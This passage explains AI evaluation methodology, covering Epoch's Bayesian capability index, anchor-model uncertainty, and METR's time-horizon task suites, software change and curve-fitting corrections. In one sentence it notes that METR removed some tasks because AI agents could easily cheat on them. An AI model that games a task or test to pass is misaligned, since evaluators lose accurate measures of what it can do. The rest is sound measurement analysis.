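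Epoch changed the index's statistical method in November 2026. Ho and colleagues had fitted a single best set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. Their error bars showed how far a model's capability could move before the fit became 5% worse, a cut-off with no clear meaning as a probability. The index now uses a Bayesian method that produces many plausible sets of values, normally 4,000. A model's published score is its average across these sets, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch made the change to justify its uncertainty estimates better and to compare models directly.

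The new method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. It assumes that scores scatter most near the middle of the curve and less near its ends. For example, if a benchmark's scores typically scatter by 10 points around an expected 50%, they would scatter by 6 points around an expected 90%.

Epoch AI now requires a model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify. It previously accepted any four scores, even four of 98%, which show little except that the model is well above the benchmarks' difficulty. Epoch AI keeps all of a qualifying model's scores, including those near 0% or 100%.

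The formula never quite reaches 100%, so Epoch changes perfect scores to 99.9%, and zeros to 0.1%. The exact limit can affect the results. Tim H (2026) raised this objection in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* within two weeks of the change. On the benchmark in the worked example, a score of 99.9% taken alone would imply a capability of about 190, and a score of 99% would imply 173. In the index, the model's other scores reduce the effect, but a choice between two reasonable limits shouldn't matter much if the scale is sound.

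### What "no uncertainty" means for the anchors

The two anchor models have no error bars. Epoch rescales each of the plausible sets separately, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150 in every one. Here are three invented sets, with capabilities on the raw scale that the computer uses before this step:

| Set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raw | GPT-5, raw | New model, raw | New model on the index |
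|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 160.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 161.1 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 163.3 |

In this example, the data leave some uncertainty about the two anchors and none about the new model. Rescaling fixes the anchors at 130 and 150, which moves all the uncertainty into the new model's score. An interval on the index therefore describes a model's position relative to the anchors. Although GPT-5's score is fixed, Epoch is no more certain about what it can do than about what other well-tested models can do.

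Uncertainty about the anchors has a larger effect on the scores of models further from them. A model at 1.0 on the raw scale would score between 138.9 and 141.1 across the three sets, while one at 4.0 would score between 170.0 and 174.4. This matters more as AI improves. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. That is 24 points above GPT-5, a larger gap than the one between the anchors.

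The intervals of two recent models can overlap a good deal even when their order is clear, because uncertainty about the anchors moves both models up or down together. One model could be ahead in nearly all of the plausible sets, so it is better to compare the two within each set.

Changing the anchor values would be harmless if Epoch AI also converted all the old scores, as one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. But scores also shift slightly whenever Epoch AI refits the index with new data, even for models with no new results. Anyone who compares a new benchmark with ECI scores should therefore take all the scores from the same fit and record the date of that fit.

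### Which older models take a new benchmark

Fixing two models on the scale doesn't guarantee that anyone will run them on new benchmarks. Epoch AI prioritizes leading new models from the main developers, and is also interested in the best open models, models from outside the United States, and models whose training compute it has estimated. *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) says that Epoch AI also ran benchmarks on older and smaller models to study broad trends.

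These are general priorities, and Epoch has no fixed list of older models to test on every new benchmark. For the 32 benchmarks from outside leaderboards, it largely depends on which models other people have tested. The index has two permanent reference points and a changing collection of other models, so it is much looser than a fixed panel.

A fixed list would also have limits, because an old model can be too weak to be useful. On a new benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.14, for example, GPT-5 would be expected to score about 6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 0.4%. An evaluator could conclude from these scores that the benchmark was hard, but could hardly estimate how hard. To link the benchmark, the evaluator needs models that score nearer 50%, and these will mostly be recent ones.

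A sensible rule would be to run each new benchmark on several models from different developers that already have many other scores and are spread over the range where the benchmark can tell models apart. A few trial questions would usually be enough to find that range. The chosen models should include the anchors when the anchors are strong enough. Otherwise, more recent panel models can connect the benchmark to the rest of the scale.

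Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's index software for its own use and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Most of the roughly 300 models in its data came from Epoch's public collection and had few results on the internal benchmarks. Because so few results connect the internal and public benchmarks, Anthropic's index scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public scores.

### The newest benchmarks probably look too hard

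Ho and colleagues warned that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on these at first, so most scores are on the flat lower part of the curve, where evaluators can't easily distinguish a very hard benchmark from a moderately hard one with a steeper slope.

Suppose two models with index scores of 145 and 150 take a new test of 300 questions, and the weaker one gets 3 right while the stronger one gets 6. The formula then gives the test a difficulty of 178. If the weaker model had got one more question right by a lucky guess, the estimate would have been 197. That 19-point increase is almost as large as the gap between the two anchor models that set the index's scale.

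Running more old models that score at the floor adds cost but little information. Better estimates require models that score well. Until those exist, an evaluator can compare models already tested on the new benchmark, but should be wary of claims about how capable a future model would need to be to solve half of it.

### Is capability one number?

The formula implies that a model with higher capability than another should be expected to do better on every benchmark, whatever the subject. Real models don't behave like this, and Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully describe them. They used one because few people had tried linking AI benchmarks before, and they wanted to see whether the simplest version would work.

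The formula predicted benchmark scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But some of its errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues also point to an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch, which found a second dimension in much the same data. Burnham called it "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

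Epoch now publishes separate indices for some subjects. Summaries on Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, the page of the researcher who leads its work on the index, include a comparison from September 2026:

| Model | General index | Software engineering index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

The two indexes rank the two models in opposite orders. Neither order is wrong, but a single score for each model can't reproduce both.

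Specialisation can also bias a link. If an evaluator ran a new coding benchmark only on Claude models, the models would probably score higher than their general capabilities suggest. The evaluator would conclude that the benchmark was easier than it is, and would then underestimate models from other developers. Testing more Claude models would make the estimate look more precise but would not correct the bias.

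Researchers can instead give each model several abilities and each question a set of weights for how much it depends on each ability. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage et al., 2026) does this with the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. Its method keeps one general ability that counts on every question and adds more specific ones. Using a model's answers to 16 questions, the method predicted the model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points, and it did better than a version with a single ability.

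Their results support both sides of the argument. Using more than one ability improves the predictions, but a general ability is useful enough that they built their method around it. They also had advantages that Epoch lacks, because every model had answered every question and the main analysis left out reasoning models. A preliminary check suggested that the method works for reasoning models too.

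A scale that measures more abilities also needs more anchor models. Two anchors are enough for one dimension, but unless evaluators add other constraints, two dimensions need three anchors and four would need five. The extra anchors are needed because, with more than one dimension, evaluators can also rotate or mix the axes without changing the predictions. Each model would also need enough scores to estimate all of its abilities, and the average model in the 2025 paper had about seven.

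For most new benchmarks, the general index is a reasonable first guide to what each panel model should score. If the benchmark covers a subject with its own index, an evaluator can also use that index. It is likely to suit the benchmark better, but it rests on less evidence, since Epoch requires only two benchmarks in the subject with scores between 5% and 95%.

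## Telling a change of method from a change in the models

Linking benchmarks through shared models works only if those models stay the same from one test to the next. Every use of a panel relies on much the same argument, which has three premises:

1. Evaluators measured the same snapshot of a model twice.
2. They used a different method the second time.
3. Apart from chance, nothing else that affects the result had changed.

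If all three are true, any difference between the two results comes from the method, from chance, or from both.

Even if the first premise is true, the model can behave differently, because evaluators reach most models through an interface that can itself affect the results. Epoch AI mentions that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a gap of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An evaluator who moves to new software may switch interfaces without noticing. This is also a change of method, but the evaluator might wrongly attribute its effect to a new scaffold or new tasks.

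The third premise can fail when agents have web access, because even an unchanged snapshot can then read pages published since the first test. According to Epoch AI, the worst case is that it finds the original dataset or a site that has copied part of a problem. An old model could therefore score higher on an old benchmark than it did at release, only because more of the answers are online.

Even when the premises hold, the argument doesn't show which method is better. Evaluators need other evidence for that, such as the discovery that some tasks had faulty scoring. The argument also shows the effect of the method only on the models they ran, and the effect may differ on others.

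### Splitting a result into its parts

Statisticians would write the argument as an equation:

log result = model effect + method effect + interaction + noise

The model effect is how capable the model is, regardless of the method. The method effect is how much a method raises or lowers results for all models alike. The interaction is any further advantage or disadvantage a method gives one model. For example, the multiple-choice format in HELM helped Anthropic-LM and hurt OPT. Noise is the variation between exact repeats of a measurement. The logarithm suits time horizons because they grow by multiplication. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 minutes is as large a step as going from 2 to 4 hours.

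When evaluators subtract a model's old result from its new one, the model effect cancels out:

log new result − log old result = change in method effect + change in interaction + noise

One re-run gives only the sum of the method effect, the interaction between method and model, and the noise. With several models, evaluators can treat the average change as the method effect and each model's departure from that average as interaction plus noise. To separate interaction from noise, they have to repeat some measurements without changing anything, which shows how large the noise is.

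The distinction between the method effect and the interaction matters most for trends. Here are two invented models released three years apart:

| | Older model | Newer model | Doublings between them | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 4 minutes | 256 minutes | 6 | 6 months |
| New method doubles both horizons | 8 minutes | 512 minutes | 6 | 6 months |
| New method halves the older model's horizon and doubles the newer one's | 2 minutes | 512 minutes | 8 | 4.5 months |

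If a change of method shifts every model's score by the same amount, the trend line moves up or down but its slope stays the same. If the shift varies with release date, the slope changes, so progress seems faster or slower even though the models haven't changed. If the shift varies between models in a way unrelated to release date, it mostly adds scatter around the line, but in a small panel it can change the slope by chance.

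METR's data contain a possible example of each kind of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people would affect the trend. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the times for those tasks would be too short, which would lower the strongest models' horizons in particular and could change the doubling time.

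### Why shared tasks make small differences visible

METR publishes a confidence interval with each horizon. When a model is re-run, a change of method can affect its estimate even if the new estimate falls inside the old interval.

As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, METR builds the intervals by drawing random samples of its task families (groups of similar tasks), then of the tasks within them, then of the attempts at each task. It repeats the calculation for many such samples, separately for each model. The interval therefore shows how far the horizon might move if METR had happened to choose other tasks. The post names the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty. But two measurements on the same tasks share that source of error. If the collection happens to suit a model, it raises both results, and most of the advantage disappears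 when evaluators subtract one from the other. In symbols, where A and B are the two results:

variance(A − B) = variance(A) + variance(B) − 2 × covariance(A, B)

The covariance measures how much the two results rise and fall together. It is zero when the two sets of tasks are unrelated and can be nearly as large as the variances when the tasks are identical.

Suppose a model attempts 170 tasks eight times each. It always solves a third of them, always fails another third and solves the rest half the time, so its average success rate is 50%. If it attempted a fresh set of 170 similar tasks, its average would typically move by about 3.2 percentage points. If it repeated the same tasks, its average would move by only about 0.8 points, because only its luck on the tasks it sometimes solves would vary.

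Suppose that evaluators switch to new software and the success rate falls by 3 points. If they treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points, and the fall looks like chance. If they compare the results task by task, the standard error is about 1.1 points, and the fall is unlikely to be chance. The second figure assumes that the software affects all tasks about equally. If the effect is uneven, the standard error would be somewhat larger, though usually still much smaller than 4.6 points.

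### METR's larger task suite

METR changed its tasks and its software together in January 2026, and METR published enough detail for outsiders to attempt the separation.

The original suite of March 2025, TH1, had 170 tasks. For its successor, TH1.1, METR removed 15 tasks and added 73, for a total of 228. It also revised 53 of the tasks it kept: 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new estimate of how long they take people, and 13 got both. The other 102 tasks, less than half of the new suite, were unchanged. The 13 tasks with only a new time estimate stayed the same for the AI agents, but changing a task's estimated length still changes the fitted curve and thus the horizon.

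METR mostly revised or removed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or agents could easily cheat on them. The added tasks came from HCAST, METR's large collection of software tasks, and had passed quality checks too late for the first suite. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and relied on estimates for the others.

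METR switched its software from Vivaria, which it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute. The agents' scaffold and prompts changed with it, so "software" here means most of the test set-up.

METR's side-by-side comparison gives old and new figures for seven of the 14 models it re-estimated, here in order of release, with confidence intervals in brackets:

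| Model | Released | TH1, minutes | TH1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
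| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

METR says the new estimates generally lie within the old intervals. Six of the seven do, and GPT-4 1106 falls just below its interval. This is weak reassurance, because the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share many tasks. The intervals for the strongest models became much narrower because the new suite has more long tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

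On a logarithmic scale, the seven changes average a fall of about 4%. The method effect in the equation is therefore close to zero, and the changes are nearly all interaction and noise. But that average depends heavily on the choice of models. The five from 2025 rose by about 23% on average, and the two versions of GPT-4 fell by about 48%.

The gap between the two groups grew by a factor of about 2.3. This kind of interaction changes a trend, and METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the update subtitled "Now 10x/Year", called the faster estimate of progress the most relevant news for people who follow AI. But METR attributes the change in the trend to revised estimates for models that were already out.

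Among the five models from 2025, the change shows no clear pattern by date. GPT-5 rose the most, and the newest model, Claude Opus 4.5, rose by only 11%. The evidence that the new method affects older models differently therefore comes mainly from two versions of a single OpenAI model. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the suite without rigid rules for choosing tasks. It considers the new suite better overall.

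GPT-4's horizon may also be unusually sensitive to small changes in performance. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 models on the 228 tasks and estimated how hard each task is for AI. Tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI too, but the difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon falls in this range is nearly as likely to complete an 8-minute task as a 4-minute one, so a slightly lower success rate can mean a much shorter horizon. The fall in GPT-4's horizon from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes could therefore reflect a small change in its performance.

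This is a problem with the equation as well as with GPT-4. Whether a new method appears to affect some models more than others depends on whether the results are expressed as success rates or horizons. If the method lowered two models' success rates by the same 3 percentage points, their horizons could still fall by very different percentages. Evaluators should therefore check the change in success rates on shared tasks before using horizons to conclude that a method lowers older models' results more.

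### Tasks or software?

METR changed both the tasks and the software, so the table above can't show how much each contributed. To find out, METR also measured three models in all four combinations. The horizons are in minutes:

| | o3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks, Vivaria | 94 | 9.2 | 56 |
| Old tasks, Inspect | 78 | 6.0 | 59 |
| New tasks, Vivaria | 116 | 6 | 56 |
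| New tasks, Inspect | 119 | 5 | 57 |

The last row differs slightly from the main comparison, which gives 121 minutes for o3 and 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This difference, which METR doesn't explain, shows that a gap of a few per cent may mean nothing.

For o3, the horizon rose 27%, from 94 to 119 minutes. One way to divide this rise between the software and the tasks is to change the software first. On the old tasks, moving to Inspect lowered the horizon by 17%, from 94 to 78 minutes. Changing the tasks then raised it by 53%, from 78 to 119 minutes.

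The other way is to change the tasks first. While still using Vivaria, the new tasks raised the horizon from 94 to 116 minutes, or 23%, and moving to Inspect then added 3%. In this order, the software made almost no difference. Both calculations start at 94 minutes, end at 119 and use only METR's figures.

| | o3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software first: effect of software | −17% | −35% | +5% |
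| Software first: effect of tasks | +53% | −17% | −3% |
| Tasks first: effect of tasks | +23% | −35% | 0% |
| Tasks first: effect of software | +3% | −17% | +2% |
| Both changes together | +27% | −46% | +2% |

The order matters here because the effect of the software depends on the tasks. This is another interaction, between two parts of the method, and it isn't visible in the equation because the equation has only a single "method effect".

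For GPT-4o, the software accounts for about 70% of the fall (on the logarithmic scale) if it changes first, and about 30% if it changes second. METR also reports the horizons on the new tasks only to the nearest minute, so the fall from 6 minutes to 5 could be anything from no change to a drop of 31%.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the total change is too small to split into meaningful shares. The software's share is about 300% with one order of the steps and 100% with the other, although no single step moved the horizon by more than about 5%. A percentage share is informative only when the total change is well above the noise.

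For o3, averaging the two orders gives a fall of 8% from the software and a rise of 37% from the tasks. The average is a reasonable convention if someone needs one number for each change, but neither figure is the effect of any change METR made. The four original horizons are more informative and take up little more space.

If evaluators can run only one of the two middle measurements, the better choice depends on what they want to know. Running the old tasks on the new software shows how to adjust the old series of results for the software change. Running the new tasks on the old software is more relevant to future results, because they will all use the new tasks. For o3, the first measurement alone would have suggested a sizeable software effect, and the second alone almost none.

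### Did the software matter little?

METR attributes the changed horizons mainly to the new tasks and random noise, and says the new software accounts for "a relatively small share" of the change. Its figures for the new tasks mostly support this. The horizons of o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ by only 2% to 3% between the old and new software, no more than the unexplained gaps between METR's own tables.

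A footnote contains stronger evidence. OpenAI was about to withdraw GPT-4-32k-0314, so METR tested it on the new tasks while still using Vivaria. This seems to be the model that the main comparison lists as GPT-4 0314. If so, its 35% fall involved no change of software, and at least one of the two large falls that steepened the trend was due entirely to the new tasks and chance.

On the old tasks, the software looks more important. METR ran five models on them with both programs:

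| Model | Vivaria, minutes | Inspect, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) | +5% |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) | −7% |

The average change is a fall of only about 6% because rises and falls partly cancel. Ignoring direction, the typical change is about 23%. Some of this is noise, but the intervals overlap too much to tell how much.

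METR therefore also used paired t-tests, which compare a model's two scores on each task. GPT-4o and o3 both scored significantly higher under Vivaria. The intervals for o3, 49 to 171 minutes and 39 to 150 minutes, overlap too much to show this difference. METR considers the t-test results reasonable evidence that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and prompts, and that they happened to perform slightly better with Vivaria's.

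The other three models showed no significant difference, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon moved by 34%, twice as far as o3's. This is probably because the t-test compares average scores over all the tasks, while a strong model's horizon depends heavily on the longest ones. The old suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so a few lucky or unlucky runs on those could shift the horizon a lot while barely changing the average score.

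METR also compared the models' scores under the two programs task by task and found a significant difference on only three tasks. With five models, this test has little power and could have missed many real but modest differences. The average score was higher under Vivaria on 51 tasks and under Inspect on 31, a split METR attributes to GPT-4o and o3. METR looked closely at the tasks with the largest differences and found no systematic pattern.

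METR's statement fairly describes the average model, and the evidence for it is strongest on the new tasks, which METR kept using. The statement is less convincing for individual models, since the software could account for most of GPT-4o's fall. METR also has not published the four-way comparison for GPT-5 and GPT-4 1106, the two models that moved the most. If moving to Inspect lowered GPT-4 1106's horizon by as much as it lowered GPT-4o's on the old tasks, the move would explain about half of GPT-4 1106's fall.

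Both models that did better under Vivaria came from OpenAI, and the three that showed no clear difference came from Anthropic. Five models are too few to show that the developer matters. GPT-4o was also the weakest of the five, and its score fell the most, which would fit Epoch's finding that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. Running a few weak Anthropic models and strong OpenAI ones under both programs would help tell these explanations apart.

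### Epoch AI's re-runs

Epoch AI has also re-run models after changing a method, but has published less detail. Its *SWE-bench Verified* records a major upgrade on 12 February 2026 to the scaffold, the environments the agents work in and the limits on how much text they can process. Epoch re-ran "key models", and their performance improved significantly. Its default graph now shows only results from the new version onwards.

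The models were the same, so the improvement must come from the upgrade, apart from any effect of chance or changes by the providers. Epoch's page doesn't separate the effects of the three changes or list old and new scores side by side, so readers can't tell whether the upgrade helped all models equally.

There are reasons to expect it didn't. A better scaffold probably helps weak models more, which would make progress look slower. Higher limits probably help models that reason at length, most of them recent, which would make progress look faster. Without the scores for each model, we can't tell which effect was larger or whether they cancelled out.

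Epoch numbers its versions and notes whether it expects each change to affect scores. It expected no effect from the next three updates, which fixed a counting error and added new tools, among other things. Such a judgement takes far fewer resources than a re-run, but evaluators can be wrong about which changes are harmless. Running even one or two panel models would test their judgement.

Evaluators can sometimes re-run only the part of a test that has changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes an error in the statement of one problem in the hardest section of FrontierMath. Epoch corrected the problem and re-ran it on every model that had scored over 10% on that section. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort solved it, and Epoch adjusted the scores accordingly.

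Here Epoch changed one thing and could see exactly which models it affected. Even this small correction interacted with the model being tested, because it benefited only two versions of one recent model. Epoch also assumed that models scoring below 10% would fail the corrected problem. They probably would have, but this assumption meant that a weak model could not gain from the correction even by luck.

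This approach becomes impractical when there are many corrections. The second version of the benchmark was released in June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected and 7 removed problems in that section, and 123 corrected and 5 removed in the easier sections. To compare scores across the two versions, evaluators again need models that have been run on both.

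## Re-analysing stored results without running the models again

Some changes to an evaluation method don't require running the models again. METR, for example, uses a statistical calculation to turn each model's passes and failures into a time horizon. If METR finds a better calculation, it can re-analyse the passes and failures it already has, without a re-run to collect new answers.

A re-analysis can include models that are unavailable or awkward to run. For example, METR left GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 out of TH1.1 because running them would have required major changes to the scaffold. Researchers can still apply a new calculation to these models' results on the original suite, which remain available.

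The original and new results come from the same answers, so any difference between them must come from the analysis. After a re-run, a difference could also come from a provider's changes or from luck in the second round of attempts.

### What to keep, and what it can't replace

An overall percentage is rarely enough for a re-analysis. Evaluators should keep at least these records:

| Record | What it allows later |
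|---|---|
| Score for every attempt at every task | Fitting a different curve, or leaving out faulty tasks |
| Prompts and full outputs | Marking the answers again under a different rule |
| Versions of the model, tasks, scaffold and grader | Checking which results are comparable |
| Every human attempt at a task, including failures | Correcting the estimated task lengths |
| Code for the original analysis | Reproducing the old result before changing anything |

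HELM published its prompts and raw answers, and METR publishes raw data and analysis code. But METR's published data on how long tasks take humans has gaps. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) had to treat these times as exact because some of the raw data was unavailable, and warned that the resulting error ranges were too narrow.

Re-analysis can't show how a model would have done on tasks it never tried. If a task's instructions were wrong, evaluators can drop the task, but they can't tell whether the model would have solved a corrected version. They also can't give a withdrawn model a better scaffold or more time.

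A model that scored near a test's ceiling will still be near it after re-analysis. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says that of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's suite estimated to take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. METR put the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Narrowing that interval much would require more long tasks.

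### METR's formula

METR's note on modelling assumptions gives the formula for a model's chance of completing a task:

success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the S-shaped curve that Epoch also uses. The model's 50% time horizon is h. On a task of that length the two logarithms cancel, leaving σ(0), or 50%. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Here are the predictions for two invented models that both have a one-hour horizon:

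| Task length | Slope 1 | Slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |

The same two numbers give the horizon for 80% success, h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is 15 minutes for the first model and 30 minutes for the second.

The formula closely resembles the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. But Epoch estimates difficulty from the models' scores, while METR uses the time humans take to complete each task, so METR's scale is already in minutes and needs no anchor models.

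A computer finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. METR gives each task in a large family less weight, so twenty similar tasks count less than twenty unrelated ones. It also fits each model separately, so a new model's results don't change older models' horizons.

Fitting both the horizon and the slope requires results for individual tasks, or at least for groups of them. Suppose half of a test's tasks take people 15 minutes and half take an hour, and the only surviving record is an overall score of 65%. A model with a 60-minute horizon and a slope of 1 would get this score, with 80% on the short tasks and 50% on the long ones, but so would a model with a 48-minute horizon and a slope of 2, with 91% and 39%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) ran into this problem with other organisations' benchmarks. Where only an overall score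 was available, METR assumed the average slope from its own tasks, which is about 0.87 in the units used here.

### The mistake METR corrected in March 2026

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in how it fitted these curves. The fit included regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values that is often used to stop a fit from following noise. METR's penalty grew with the square of the slope, β, so it made every curve slightly too flat. METR fixed this by making the penalty too small to have any practical effect.

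The flatter curves had raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. A strong model's results are mostly on tasks shorter than its horizon, and a weak model's are mostly on longer ones. In this invented example, the strong model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and the weak one on 20% of eight-minute tasks:

| | Horizon with slope 1 | Horizon with slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
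| Strong model | 8 hours | 11.3 hours |
| Weak model | 2 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

A flatter curve makes the strong model's success rate fall more slowly from 80% as tasks get longer, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. The weak model's success rate rises more slowly from 20% as tasks get shorter, so it reaches 50% at a shorter length.

In METR's data, the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It had a smaller effect on earlier models, though it changed their 80% horizons more. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at METR's January estimate of a 131-day doubling time. The mistake had made progress look slightly too fast, even though METR had used the same calculation for every model.

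METR's January comparison of its two task suites predates the correction, so the horizons in it are comparable with each other but not with horizons calculated after 3 March.

### Other curves for the same results

In its note, METR then tried eleven alternatives to the standard fit to see how much other reasonable choices would change the results. For Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model METR had measured at the time, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Estimates for other models generally varied less.

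Opus 4.6 was so sensitive because METR had few tasks near its 12-hour horizon and none longer than 30 hours. The far end of its curve therefore depended heavily on easier tasks. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Even a few failures make a steep curve fit badly, so the best-fitting curve is flatter, which raises a strong model's 50% horizon.

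To show how much this matters, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its results were strictly better, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. METR had noted in January that a model that improves on very long tasks can similarly end up with a lower 80% horizon, because two parameters can't fit both ends of the curve separately.

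Several of the alternatives are meant to avoid this problem. One caps the chance of success at 99.5%, even on trivial tasks. Others use curves that approach 100% more slowly. The simplest replaces the formula with the average success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

Most of the alternative curves gave recent models shorter 50% horizons, but still within METR's published intervals. This is weak reassurance, as it was in the comparison of METR's two task suites, because the intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and all of these curves use the same tasks.

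METR also checked which method made the best predictions. It left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted each model's results on the missing family. It left out whole families because a single missing task could be very similar to others in its family, which would make the test too easy. The best predictions came from the standard S-curve with the same slope for all models. METR concluded that the noise added by estimating a separate slope for each model outweighs the benefit.

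METR's mistake was therefore to pull the slopes towards zero, rather than to use regularisation at all. When it pulled them towards their average instead, the predictions improved, and they kept improving as the pull got stronger, until all the slopes were equal.

With a common slope, the horizon of Opus 4.6 is a little over 8 hours. One disadvantage is that METR could no longer fit each model separately. Every new model would slightly change the common slope, and therefore the horizons of all the older models.

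### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Even with a common slope, METR's formula assumes that every doubling of task length makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in their October 2026 re-analysis. The simpler of their two methods uses this formula:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log t)

Here p is the chance of success and α is the model's ability. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, and the only firm requirement is that difficulty never falls as tasks get longer. All models share the same f and β. If f is a straight line, the formula is the same as METR's with a common slope.

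METR had suggested a spline in January and tried one in March, but it didn't predict better than the common slope. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because METR fitted a separate spline to each model. They used a shared spline, which let them estimate its shape from all 26 models.

Task difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so comparing older models by horizons in this range is misleading. Suppose a model succeeds on 50% of 4-minute tasks and 45% of 16-minute tasks. Another model that succeeds on 50% of the 16-minute tasks has four times the horizon, but is only 5 points better on those tasks. Among stronger models, a fourfold difference in horizon reflects a much larger gap in success rates. With METR's average slope, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on about 23% of four-hour tasks, 27 points less than a model with a four-hour horizon.

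The new method changed the estimates most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian show six such models, and some of the models' new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the new curves and the old one are nearly the same. A panel of only GPT-4-era models would therefore calibrate a new time-horizon suite poorly, because their horizons could double or halve with hardly any change in what the models can do.

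Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities, α, directly. After rescaling, these matched METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996, more closely than the newly estimated horizons did. METR's figures therefore seem to work well as a general scale of ability, even where the number of minutes is wrong. Ability is also the safer basis for comparing two models from the GPT-4 era.

Their second method estimates a difficulty for each task and allows for repeated attempts having similar results. If attempts were independent, METR's formula with a common slope would predict that a model gets the same result on every attempt for about 60% of tasks. The actual figure was 83%, so evaluators with a limited budget would probably learn more from adding tasks than from repeating the same ones.

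### Errors in the human times

Both METR's standard fit and this re-analysis treat the human times as exact, but those times are quite noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between about a third of and three times the task's true length. For tasks whose length someone estimated, the range is from a quarter of to four times the true length.

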